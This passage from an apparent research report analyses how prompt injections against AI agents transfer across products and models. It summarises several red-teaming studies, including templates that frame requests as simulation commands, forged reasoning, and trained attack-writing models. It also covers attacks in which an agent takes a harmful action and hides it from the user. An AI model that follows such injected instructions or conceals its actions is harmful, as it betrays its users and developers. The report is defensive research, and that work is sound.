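The researchers also repeated the credentials attack in all seven frameworks with three models, running one of the models both with and without reasoning. Across those 28 combinations, the injection's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker would therefore need to know more than which model a product uses to predict the result.

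The zero for OpenCode is little reassurance to its users, because Kan and colleagues didn't tune the injection to OpenCode, and an attacker who did might get through. The figure for Claude Code doesn't measure the risk to a typical customer, who would be using one of Anthropic's models. The test setup also approved tool calls automatically whenever a framework required confirmation. Some people would refuse in ordinary use, so the third term of the reuse formula might be lower in practice than in the experiment.

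The measured success rate of the overwriting attack can depend heavily on how success is defined. In Claude Code, the model overwrote the note in all 100 tasks but inserted the attacker's specified text in only 23. Kan and colleagues counted only those 23 as successes, which suits an attacker who wants to plant a particular false statement, but all 100 would count for one who only wants to destroy the note.

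### Measuring the reuse rate directly

None of these studies took an injection that worked on one independently built product and tried it on others running the same model. Researchers would need a group of products from different developers, and the developers or the provider would have to confirm the exact model version. The researchers would search for an injection on one product with a fixed budget, freeze the text, and deliver it to all the others. They would then repeat the process with each product as the starting point, so that one unusually weak or well-defended product didn't determine the result. With 30 products, this gives 870 ordered pairs (30 × 29).

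The action would have to be harmless but real, such as a call to a test address that the researchers control. They would need logs to confirm that each product had read the text. They could use the same logs to tell whether an attack failed because the model ignored the instruction, because the product had no suitable tool, or because a filter or a person stopped the call. They could then estimate the three terms in the formula separately. Researchers should also test each injection unchanged and with its action part adapted, and report the two rates separately.

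Researchers would have to run at least some of the products again on another model to separate the model's effect from the product's. Kan and colleagues do this for frameworks, and their design could be extended to finished products with their own filters and permissions.

The number of products tested matters more than the number of attempts on each. If an injection works on 30% of products, a random sample of 30 would estimate that rate to within about 16 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and a sample of 300 to within about 5. Sending the text to the same 30 products a hundred times would show how consistently each one responds, but would hardly improve the estimate for products outside the sample. Products that share a system prompt or a filter would add less information than products that share neither. Recruitment could also bias the result, because developers who agree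 to such a test are probably more careful about security than those who refuse.

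## Reuse across different models

An attacker often can't tell which model a product runs on, and the developer may soon switch to another. If an injection works on only one model, it becomes less useful each time a product switches away from that model. If it also works on models from other providers, the attacker can try it on almost any product that reads outside text.

How much of an attack carries over to another model depends on what the attacker reuses. They can send the same text, or keep a template and change the request inside it. They can also reuse a tool that produces attacks, such as a language model trained to write injections, to generate new text for each model. If the original text fails on a new model, the template or the tool may still be useful.

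### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest test of the same injection text across different models grew out of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Gray Swan AI ran with government AI institutes in the UK and US and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

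In each scenario the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a product review, a comment in a code file or a panel on a web page. Depending on the scenario, the agent called tools, edited code or operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then didn't reveal it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

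Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker often wouldn't have. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters. The results therefore mostly reflect the probability that the override works, which is the first term of the reuse formula.

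To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and two others, changing only the model, but skipped the screen-based scenarios for four models that can't read images. Of the full set, 53% succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

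The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on.

| Model the attacks came from | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | Above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

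The entry for Opus on itself is a baseline for the others, because attacks often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had worked on. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate for these reruns on the Claude and GPT models only as 50% or more. An attack that worked on Opus may therefore be about as likely to work on a different model as on Opus a second time.

Some injections seem to work only on one model or a few weak ones. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models.

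### How the competition could inflate transfer

The organisers reran only attacks that had already worked at least once. The resulting rates therefore don't apply to untested injections, for which the competition's 3.2% success rate is a better guide.

Participants could also switch between models during the competition. The organisers hid the models' names, but someone who found a method that worked on one model could adapt it for the rest. The organisers removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same text could enter the set as a success on both Opus and Gemini. If people tried their ideas on easier models first, many of the attacks that worked on Opus would already have worked on another model. The high transfer rate of Opus attacks would then partly reflect the order in which people worked.

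The Opus results also rest on only 44 attacks. If these were independent, a measured rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They probably weren't, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity in the competition.

Another problem is that participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, whereas they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Those 13 were probably among the easiest, so attacks from them would tend to work on other models even if their wording were unexceptional. Comparing attacks that beat strong models with attacks that beat weak ones in the same scenario would separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the scenario.

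### Text found by machine search

Text that a program has optimised against one model carries over less well to other models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) used GCG, the search method that needs a model's weights, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG put 15 tokens of apparent nonsense before the attacker's request and 15 after it. The researchers selected 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, kept only the searches that succeeded on Qwen3-4B, and tried the resulting text on seven other models.

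They tested text fitted to one task and "universal" text, which they had optimised over 18 combinations at once.

| Target model | Text fitted to one task | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

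The universal text worked less often than the fitted text on the original model but transferred better to another model. On Qwen3-32B, it kept about three-quarters of its original success rate, compared with two-fifths for the fitted text. An attacker who prepares text for many tasks may therefore also be preparing it, to some extent, for other models in the same family.

Some of the success within the Qwen family may not come from the optimised tokens. The attacker's request stayed readable in the middle of the injected text, and a plain request alone worked in about a quarter of the Slack tasks and a fifth of the banking tasks. Still, the near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude suggests that an attacker can't rely on developing text privately on a small open model and then using it on a leading closed one.

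Searching for an injection against several models at once may help it work on other models. Wang and colleagues, who studied attacks hidden among many customer reviews, found that their text transferred significantly better to an unknown model when they included more models in the search.

### The asymmetry between robust and weak models

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, so it also works on many other models. An attack on a weak model can rely on a simpler trick that fails on better-trained models. If so, effort spent finding attacks on the most robust model would also produce attacks that work on all the others.

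Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar asymmetry in a more controlled experiment. They had agents carry out ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. On each site they planted text urging the agent to click a button or link leading to the attacker's site. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked.

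All six models were tested on the same 630 cases, so nobody could adapt an attack between models. GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

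Much of this asymmetry, though, comes from the difference in how often the two models failed. They had 71 failures in common, which is 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 failures but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. The shared cases are the same in both directions, so the transfer rate will always be higher from the model with fewer failures.

Attacks that beat GPT-5 would transfer to DeepSeek-R1 more often than the reverse even if the two models' failures were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43% of all cases and GPT-5 on 13%, so 43% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 would also beat DeepSeek-R1, while only 13% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1 would also beat GPT-5. The number of shared failures is more informative. Unrelated failures would produce about 35 shared cases (80 × 273 / 630), and the actual number was twice that. The models therefore tend to fail on the same cases, but the asymmetry alone doesn't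 show that attacks on GPT-5 exploit a deeper weakness.

Only 17% of the attacks worked on Llama 4 Maverick, and about 70% of those also worked on other models. These figures resemble those of robust models, but Llama 4 Maverick probably avoided many attacks because it struggled to use the websites. It completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

Some of the overlap also comes from the page rather than the persuasive text. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Each task used either a button or a link, so these counts may also reflect differences between tasks. But when Korgul and colleagues tested both on the same email task, attacks with buttons succeeded 46% to 66% of the time across three models, compared with 6% to 9% for links.

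This arithmetic alone can't explain the Arena results. For example, the full set of attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking, while those from Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time. So the attacks from Opus were better than average, or came from easier scenarios, or both.

Injections developed against robust models may transfer better to other models than those developed against weak ones. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to write and refine readable injections, and compared what worked on Qwen3-4B with what worked on GPT-5. Generic claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored them, and the injections that did succeed fitted the attacker's action into the task the user had already set. The difference in transfer would follow if weak models fall for both kinds of injection and robust models only for the second.

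### Whether the effort on a robust model pays

Finding an injection that works on a robust model takes more attempts. About one attempt in 200 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who only cares about products built on weak models would do better to attack those models directly. Working on the robust model makes more sense if the attacker wants to reach many products without finding out which model each one uses.

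Products built on different models will also differ in their surrounding software. *INFUSE* repeated 456 successful attacks in a different agent framework, with the same model, task and attack text. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again, and the rate for individual models ranged from 9.3% to 35.7%. Some of the others might also have failed on a second run in the original framework, but the drop is still large. The Arena and TRAP kept the surrounding software fixed, so their transfer rates probably overstate how often an attack would work on another company's product that also uses a different model.

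### Templates that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues looked for reusable templates in the Arena by searching for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording. In the largest group, which contains 63 attacks, the attacker tells the model it is inside a simulation and presents the request as a command from the simulation's controls. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers of the 2025 competition had also found a template that worked on models from several companies.

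The template's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios. The organisers built the groups from successful attacks only, so the figures can't give a success rate. All 63 attacks came from one participant, who got results on many models by making small changes to one text.

Small changes in wording can make an injection succeed much more often. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to 20% of the wording in two sets of attacks so that it mentioned the user's task, for example by referring to "the meeting details" instead of "the content". Across the six models, successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task. The researchers chose these tasks because they were especially vulnerable, so the gain elsewhere could be smaller. Still, an attacker who can guess what users will ask for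 would probably do better by adapting a template than by sending it unchanged.

Some templates are tied to a model family because they imitate its message format, as the ChatInject experiments showed. In the Arena competition, injections containing forged reasoning had the highest success rate of any technique, but they did slightly worse than several others when the organisers reran them across models (27% against about 30%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because reasoning formats differ between models.

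### Reusing the system that writes the attacks

A fixed injection can stop working when a provider releases a new model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026) instead trained a small language model to write injections, then tested it on models it had not been trained against.

As with AutoInject, the training reinforces injections that succeed against the target. This fails when the target is so robust that every attempt fails, because there are no successes to reinforce. When the researchers trained directly on GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models, the success rate stayed at zero.

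They solved this by training the attack-writing model first against GPT-5-nano, an easier target, then against Luna and finally against Terra. After all three stages, it beat Terra in 45.0% of test cases within ten tries. When they skipped Luna, that fell to 1.6%. Starting with GPT-4o-mini also worked poorly. The attack-writing model learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, but after further training against Luna it beat Luna in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% when it had started with GPT-5-nano.

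The researchers then tried the Terra-trained model on six other models without further training, using AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. They compared the results with those of a stock template.

| Target model | Stock template | New text, one try | New text, within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
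| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 (Meta) | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

SecOPD is a training method meant to make a model resist injections, so the 87.1% is a poor result. The last column gives the share of test cases in which at least one of ten new injections worked.

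These figures are not transfer rates for a fixed piece of text, because the attack-writing model wrote new injections for every case. It was also given the user's task and the attacker's goal. A real attacker who plants text on a web page may not know what the user will ask, and may not get ten tries. The only fixed text in the table is the stock template, which failed completely on five of the six models.

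On GPT-6-Luna, a single try succeeded 21.4% of the time, and at least one of ten tries succeeded in 47.3% of cases. If each try had an independent 21.4% chance in every case, the ten-try figure would be 91%, so many cases must be much harder than average.

The main advantage for an attacker is that a model trained to write injections can remain effective after the target model is updated. Yin and colleagues trained the same attack-writing model further against Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its success rate within ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%. They then tested it on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. Without any training against Muse-Spark-1.3, it succeeded in 73.9% of cases, up from 22.0% before the extra training against Muse-Spark-1.2.

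The targets included no Claude models, although Claude models had been the most robust in the Arena. Three of the six targets were "flash" models, a label developers typically use for faster and cheaper versions. The results may not hold for each company's strongest models.

### Reusing written strategies

An attacker can also reuse experience without training a model. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that attacks a set of models and records what it learns in a library of strategies. Each entry describes a kind of attack, gives a general template for it, and lists the models and tasks it has worked on and the conditions in which it fails. For a new target, PIMiner selects up to three relevant entries, writes an injection and revises it over as many as ten tries.

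The researchers built the library on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimate that querying these models cost about $20, not counting a subscription for the models that planned and wrote the attacks. They then tested the library on models that had not been used to build it, in 21 of the Arena's scenarios. PIMiner succeeded in 16 of 21 on Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.2%), 13 on GPT-5.1 (61.9%) and one on Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8%). Results were similar on 30 AgentDojo cases, where it succeeded in 26, 16 and one, in the same order.

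These successes don't all come from the library, since PIMiner also learned from its failures on each new target. In a separate test that better isolates the library's effect, Wang, Yin and colleagues gave the library to an older attack method that normally starts from scratch on each case. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, successes rose from three to 11 out of 21 cases (14% to 52%). The size of the gain is uncertain with so few cases, but five other attack-writing models also did better with the library.

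The Opus result fits the asymmetry in the Arena. Experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly robust model from the same company, was almost no help against Opus. Past successful attacks seem to help an attacker considerably against models about as robust as the ones they worked on, but much less against more robust models.

### Shared training or shared habits

It is still unclear why attacks carry over between different companies' models. The models may share weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways, first on overlapping collections of text and then on examples of people giving instructions and models following them. Dziemian and colleagues lean towards this explanation because a single template worked on so many model families.

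Another possibility is that attackers read about the same tricks and try them on every model they can reach, so tricks that work widely come to dominate any collection of successful attacks. The Arena gives this view some support. Of the five template groups that Dziemian and colleagues describe, four came from one person each, and the fifth came from nine people who may have been using the same published techniques.

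Habits can't be the whole explanation, because a popular trick still has to work on each model. But they affect which attacks get tested, so they could make transfer look more common than it would be for attacks developed separately. The curriculum experiment largely avoids this problem. Before training, the attack-writing model almost never succeeded on any of the six new targets. It then trained only on OpenAI models, and what it learned also worked against models from five other companies.

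The failure of GCG's nonsense tokens suggests that different models share only some weaknesses. Text that exploits a model's reaction to particular tokens worked mostly within one model family, while readable text that makes an action seem reasonable often worked across several. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and models.

A cleaner test would assign each group of attackers a single model, keep the groups from seeing one another's work, and then try every successful injection on all the models. Automated attackers that start without a list of known tricks would be better still. If the injections still worked on other models at high rates, the attackers' shared habits would be a weak explanation, and a company that mixed models from different providers as a defence would get less protection than it might expect.

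## What an attack costs when discovery is spread over many products

An attacker pays to find an injection once, however many products they later send it to. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) argues that online crime becomes a lasting problem for the general population only when criminals can spread their one-time costs over many attacks. How far this helps someone with a working injection depends on the reuse rate q and on four other quantities:

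- N, the number of products that read the injection
- D, the discovery cost, which the attacker pays once
- c, the per-target cost of adapting the injection, getting a product to read it and turning a success into money
- v, the average value of a success to the attacker

The attacker spends D + Nc in total. The injection works on about Nq products and earns Nqv, so the expected profit is:

profit = N(qv − c) − D

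Each further product adds qv − c on average. If that is positive, the attacker recovers the discovery cost once the number of products reaches:

N* = D / (qv − c)

Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives:

cost per success = D/(Nq) + c/q

The first term shrinks as the attacker reaches more products, but the second stays the same.

### A worked case

Suppose D = $20,000, c = $2, v = $50 and q = 0.14, the reuse rate from the earlier example. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured all of them for real products. Each product brings in $7 on average (0.14 × $50) and costs $2 to attack, which leaves $5 towards the cost of discovery. The attacker therefore breaks even at 4,000 products. At 40,000 products, they have 5,600 successes for a total cost of $100,000, or $17.86 per success, of which $3.57 is discovery.

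The table shows what happens at 40,000 products if defenders make one thing twice as hard for the attacker.

| Change | Break-even | Successes | Cost per success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 products | 5,600 | $17.86 | $180,000 |
| D doubles to $40,000 | 8,000 | 5,600 | $21.43 | $160,000 |
| c doubles to $4 | 6,667 | 5,600 | $32.14 | $100,000 |
| q halves to 0.07 | 13,334 | 2,800 | $35.71 | $40,000 |

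Doubling the discovery cost, D, has little effect on the cost of a success because the extra $20,000 is spread over 5,600 successes. Halving q doubles the cost of a success at any scale, because q divides both terms. It also halves the number of victims, whereas raising D protects nobody unless the attacker gives up as a result.

If q falls below c/v, which is 0.04 here, the attacker loses money on every further product. To stop an attack on 40,000 products by raising D alone, defenders would have to raise it tenfold, to $200,000, and an attacker who could reach 80,000 products would still profit.

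When one public web page reaches every product and c is close to zero, there is no floor on q, since even an attack with a very low reuse rate is profitable if enough products read the page. Doubling D or halving q then raises the cost of a success from $3.57 to $7.14, but doubling D reduces the attacker's profit by only $20,000, while halving q reduces it by $140,000.

Both D and v could be far from the values in this example. If the discovery cost D were $20, about what Wang, Yin and colleagues spent on queries for their strategy library, the attacker would break even at four products, though labour would add to that cost. Herley stresses that access to a computer is much easier to get than money, and cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked machines, or at most 18 cents each. If v were 18 cents and q = 0.14, even an attacker who got the injection for free would lose money unless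 they could reach each product for less than about 2.5 cents. Those prices are old and apply to ordinary computers. An agent that can place orders or send out confidential files may be worth much more.

A higher discovery cost does have some advantages that the formula leaves out. The attacker has to pay for the search before knowing whether it will succeed, which could deter people with little money. The higher cost may also make new attacks arrive more slowly. Allodi and Massacci modelled attackers who face large fixed costs for developing software exploits. They predicted that mass attackers would be slow to adopt new vulnerabilities and would prefer to use only one per software version, and data on many real attacks supported these predictions. If the same is true of injections, a higher D would give the provider more time between attacks, and a repair could end a campaign before the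 attacker has reached enough products to break even.

### What developers learn from attacking their own product

Suppose a developer's hired testers need $20,000 of work to hijack its product, and a success would be worth $50 to a criminal. An attacker who had to do the search on that product would lose money. But an attacker who already has an injection from another product pays $2 to try it and can expect $7 back if the developer's product is typical. The developer therefore can't conclude from the test that nobody would bother to attack, because the testers measured D, and exposure to reused attacks depends on c and q.

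The developer could learn more by collecting injections that have worked on other products with the same model, adapting their action parts and counting how many succeed on its own product. If 1% succeed, an attempt on this product earns the attacker 50 cents on average and costs $2. Attackers who can't tell this product apart from others may still send the injection, but it will rarely work.

The cost of breaking one product remains a useful measure if the attack has no other targets. For example, a product might control laboratory equipment through tools that no other product has, so the attacker has to write and test an action part for it alone. Even then, $20,000 may be too high an estimate. If the testers spent $15,000 of it on the override part, an attacker who already has a working override from elsewhere would need only about $5,000 for the rest.

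The measure also matters for a uniquely valuable target. If hijacking a bank's payment agent is worth $1 million, an attacker will spend $20,000 on that agent alone, and the developer can see from the measure that its protection is too weak. Most products are not such valuable targets. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that attackers who put effort into each target reach far fewer people than mass attackers, so they need targets of above-average value. That value must be visible from outside and concentrated in a few targets. A payment agent may meet these conditions, but one customer-service bot among thousands probably doesn't.

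### Attacks that have to pay on average

Mass attackers are more constrained than they may seem. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of internet users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, most of these people would have been victims many times over.

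In their explanation, a mass attacker chooses one method and uses it on everyone instead of looking for each person's weakest link, so the method has to be profitable on average. To calculate the expected gain, they multiply each user's chance of falling for the method by what the attacker would take from that user, and add up the results for all the users attacked. They reduce this sum to account for the chance that a service provider such as a bank stops the fraud, then subtract the cost of reaching everyone. The profit formula above is a simplified version in which q and v are averages.

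One of their examples is a person who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into about one account per million customers. Most people with this habit escape harm because the attack, though it looks easy against a particular person, is hopeless when tried across the whole population.

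The same reasoning implies that developers who share a model can protect one another. Suppose a new defence lowers q from 0.14 to 0.01 on each product that adopts it. Once 77% of products have adopted it, the average q falls just below 0.04 and the mass attack is no longer profitable. The other 23% are as weak as before but benefit from the defence the others adopted.

Unprotected products benefit only while attackers can't identify them. In a population of 40,000 products, 9,200 are unprotected, and an attacker who could send the injection only to those would make $26,000. Herley explains why it is often difficult to select targets this way. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they need a sign that is about 500 times as common among targets worth attacking as among the rest.

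Choosing among AI products is probably easier, because developers advertise what their products can do. In the earlier breakdown of q, only 40% of the products where the override worked could carry out the requested action. If the same 40% holds across all the products, an attacker who knew which ones could carry out the action could skip the other 24,000 and still have 5,600 successes. The cost per success would fall from $17.86 to $9.29. This would save $48,000, so checking every product first would be worthwhile if it cost no more than $1.20 per product. Filters and approval rules are harder to see from outside, so it is harder for an attacker to choose products based on them.

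Competition between attackers also reduces the gain. Florêncio and Herley point out that the easiest victims are easy for everyone, so several attackers may end up dividing what they steal from the same victim. If four people use the same published template and split each $50 equally, each earns $1.75 per product and spends $2, so all four lose money even though the template was free. But this applies only to things that can be taken only once, such as an account balance. Four people can each copy the same confidential document, and each copy may keep most of its value.

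This optimistic analysis may not apply to shared models, for two reasons. First, Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want one particular victim or have motives other than money. Second, careless users are safe in their account partly because they are careless in different ways. A dog's name is a tolerable password because few people use one and the names are hard to collect. Developers who build on a leading model have the same weakness as thousands of others, which is when a mass attack is most likely to be profitable.

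### Effort that benefits other developers

If each developer's defences protect the others, developers will tend to spend too little on them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyses systems whose security depends on several people, each of whom weighs their own effort against their own losses from a failure. The result depends on how their efforts combine.

If security depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to their cost makes all the effort. Varian shows that the total is always less than would be best for the group. If participants are identical, the total doesn't rise as more people join, even though more people would benefit from it.

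Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a successful mass attack is e^(−X), where X is the developers' total effort, and that a success costs each developer ten times as much as one unit of effort. Developers acting separately would stop when the chance reached 10%, because beyond that point a little more effort would cost the developer making it more than it saved them. If 100 developers decided together, they would count all 100 losses and continue until the chance was 0.1%.

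Total effort reasonably describes defences that lower the average q across many products. Monitoring for failed attempts is closer to Varian's weakest-link case, in which the lowest effort determines everyone's security, because attackers can refine an injection on whichever product nobody monitors. They can also build a test product on the same hosted model, where the provider could see the failed attempts but other developers could not. One developer's monitoring may therefore do little to raise D.

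In Varian's third case, the best shot, only the greatest single effort counts. This could describe reports of new injections, if one good report is enough for the provider to protect everyone. Varian finds the same free riding as in the total-effort case, so each developer has an incentive to leave the work to someone else.

In his short analysis of attackers, Varian compares the defender's cost of effort, relative to its potential loss, with the attacker's cost, relative to its potential gain. The side with the lower ratio has the advantage. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, the developer would lose $100, and the attacker would gain $50. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.02, so the attacker gives up. If the attacker can use the result on ten products, its gain rises to $500 and its ratio falls to 0.002. The developer's ratio stays the same, and the attack continues even if the developer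 makes the greatest effort it can. This example extends Varian's model, which considers a single system, but it shows why a developer who counts only its own losses may not match the effort of an attacker who counts gains from many products.

For the total-effort case, Varian's remedy is to make whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for it. With a shared model, that would probably be the provider for weaknesses in how the model treats instructions, since one change to the model reaches every product. For unnecessary tools and permissions, which the provider often can't see, it would be the developer. The rule is harder to apply here because a successful injection usually needs both a model that follows it and a product that lets it act. For the weakest-link case, Varian finds that making one party pay for every failure isn't enough. A court or regulator would have to set a standard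 of care and hold liable those who fall short of it.

### Shared weaknesses and insurance

Sharing a model also changes how much losses vary from year to year, even if each product's own risk stays the same. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. On average, ten are hijacked each year, but the spread around that average depends on whether products tend to be hijacked at the same time.

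| How the failures are related | Average | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 3 | Usually between 4 and 16 products |
| One shared injection, which appears with probability 7.14% and hits 14% of products | 10 | About 36 | None in 93% of years, about 140 in the others |
| Wholly shared | 10 | About 99 | None in 99% of years, all 1,000 in the others |

In the middle row, each product's risk is still 1%, because 0.0714 × 0.14 = 0.01. The correlation between any two products' failures is 0.13, just below the reuse rate, q, of 0.14. In this simple model, the two are close whenever shared injections are rare, so measuring q well would also help an insurer estimate how strongly claims will cluster.

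Insurance normally works by pooling risks. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 31% of the average for 1,000 products and 3% for 100,000. With the shared injection, it is about 360% of the average in both cases, so adding customers hardly helps.

To pay every claim in 99% of years, an insurer would need enough money for 18 claims if failures were independent, and about 150 with the shared injection. If it collects premiums equal to the ten expected claims and investors supply the rest in return for 10% a year, customers would have to pay the equivalent of 10.8 claims with independent failures and 24 with the shared injection. The insurance costs more than twice as much with the shared injection, although customers' average loss is the same.

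This assumes the average is fixed, but reuse probably raises it too. When each success costs less, more attacks are worthwhile, so some products would face attacks that nobody would have developed for them alone.

In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguish two kinds of correlation. Correlation within a firm, when several of its own systems fail together, affects whether the firm wants insurance. Correlation across the firms that an insurer covers affects the premium. Insider attacks have high correlation within firms and low correlation across them, because a dishonest employee can damage many systems in one firm but few elsewhere. They contrast these attacks with worms such as Blaster and Sasser, which spread through flaws in Microsoft Windows and infected millions of computers worldwide.

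They simulated a market to find out which combinations allow insurance to exist, and roughly estimated real correlations from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that record attacks. Their companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), explains that supporters of cyber-insurance hope lower premiums will reward firms for better security and pooling will make each firm's losses more predictable. Strong correlation across firms makes both harder to achieve.

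Reused injections could cause correlated losses both within a company and across an insurer's customers. If a company runs its mail assistant, coding agent and customer-service bot on one model, the same template might compromise all three, which gives the company a good reason to want insurance. But if the insurer's other customers use that model too, the insurer has to charge premiums high enough to cover a year in which many of them claim at once. An injection that exploits one company's in-house tools would be easier to insure against, because it could do a lot of damage there without leading to claims from anyone else.

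*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses "systematic" for risks from shared software or servers and "systemic" for risks that spread by contagion from one firm to another. Most reused injections would be systematic, since the attacker sends the text to each product. An injection that made a mail assistant forward the same text to other companies' assistants would also be systemic, and the number of products it reached would no longer depend on the attacker's effort.

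An insurer can limit systematic risk only if it knows which customers share a weakness. For AI products, the insurer would have to ask which model and version each product runs on, and ask again whenever a developer changed models. Knowing only the provider wouldn't be enough, because the provider's customers may use different models.

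## How software exploits are reused and sold, and how injections differ

Criminals and governments were using software exploits to reuse one discovery against many targets long before language models existed. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its makers didn't intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Researchers have studied the trade in exploits for years, so the evidence on how long exploits last and who uses them is much better than the equivalent evidence for injections.

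### The life of an exploit

An exploit begins when someone finds a flaw, for example by feeding a program malformed files until it crashes. A crash alone isn't worth much, so the finder or a buyer has to develop it into code that reliably takes control of the machine. They can then use the exploit privately or sell it. Someone else may eventually find the flaw or catch the exploit in use, and the software's maker then releases a patch. The exploit still works on machines without the patch.

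*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) defines a zero-day vulnerability as a flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix. Once a fix is public, the flaw is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since the flaw became public.

Zero-days are hard to study because their owners keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had rare access to data on more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, and a flaw stayed undetected for an average of 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted ten years or more and another quarter less than 18 months. Severe flaws were no more likely than minor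 ones to be fixed quickly.

These lifetimes are close to what would happen if about 13.5% of the remaining flaws ended each year, regardless of age. The average lifetime would then be 6.9 years, with 23% lasting a decade and 20% ending within 18 months. If that is roughly right, an owner can't tell from an exploit's age how much longer it will last.

Different groups rarely found the same flaw, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. But Ablon (2017) counts a rediscovery only if the second finder also discloses the flaw, so the figures omit any government or criminal that found it and kept quiet.

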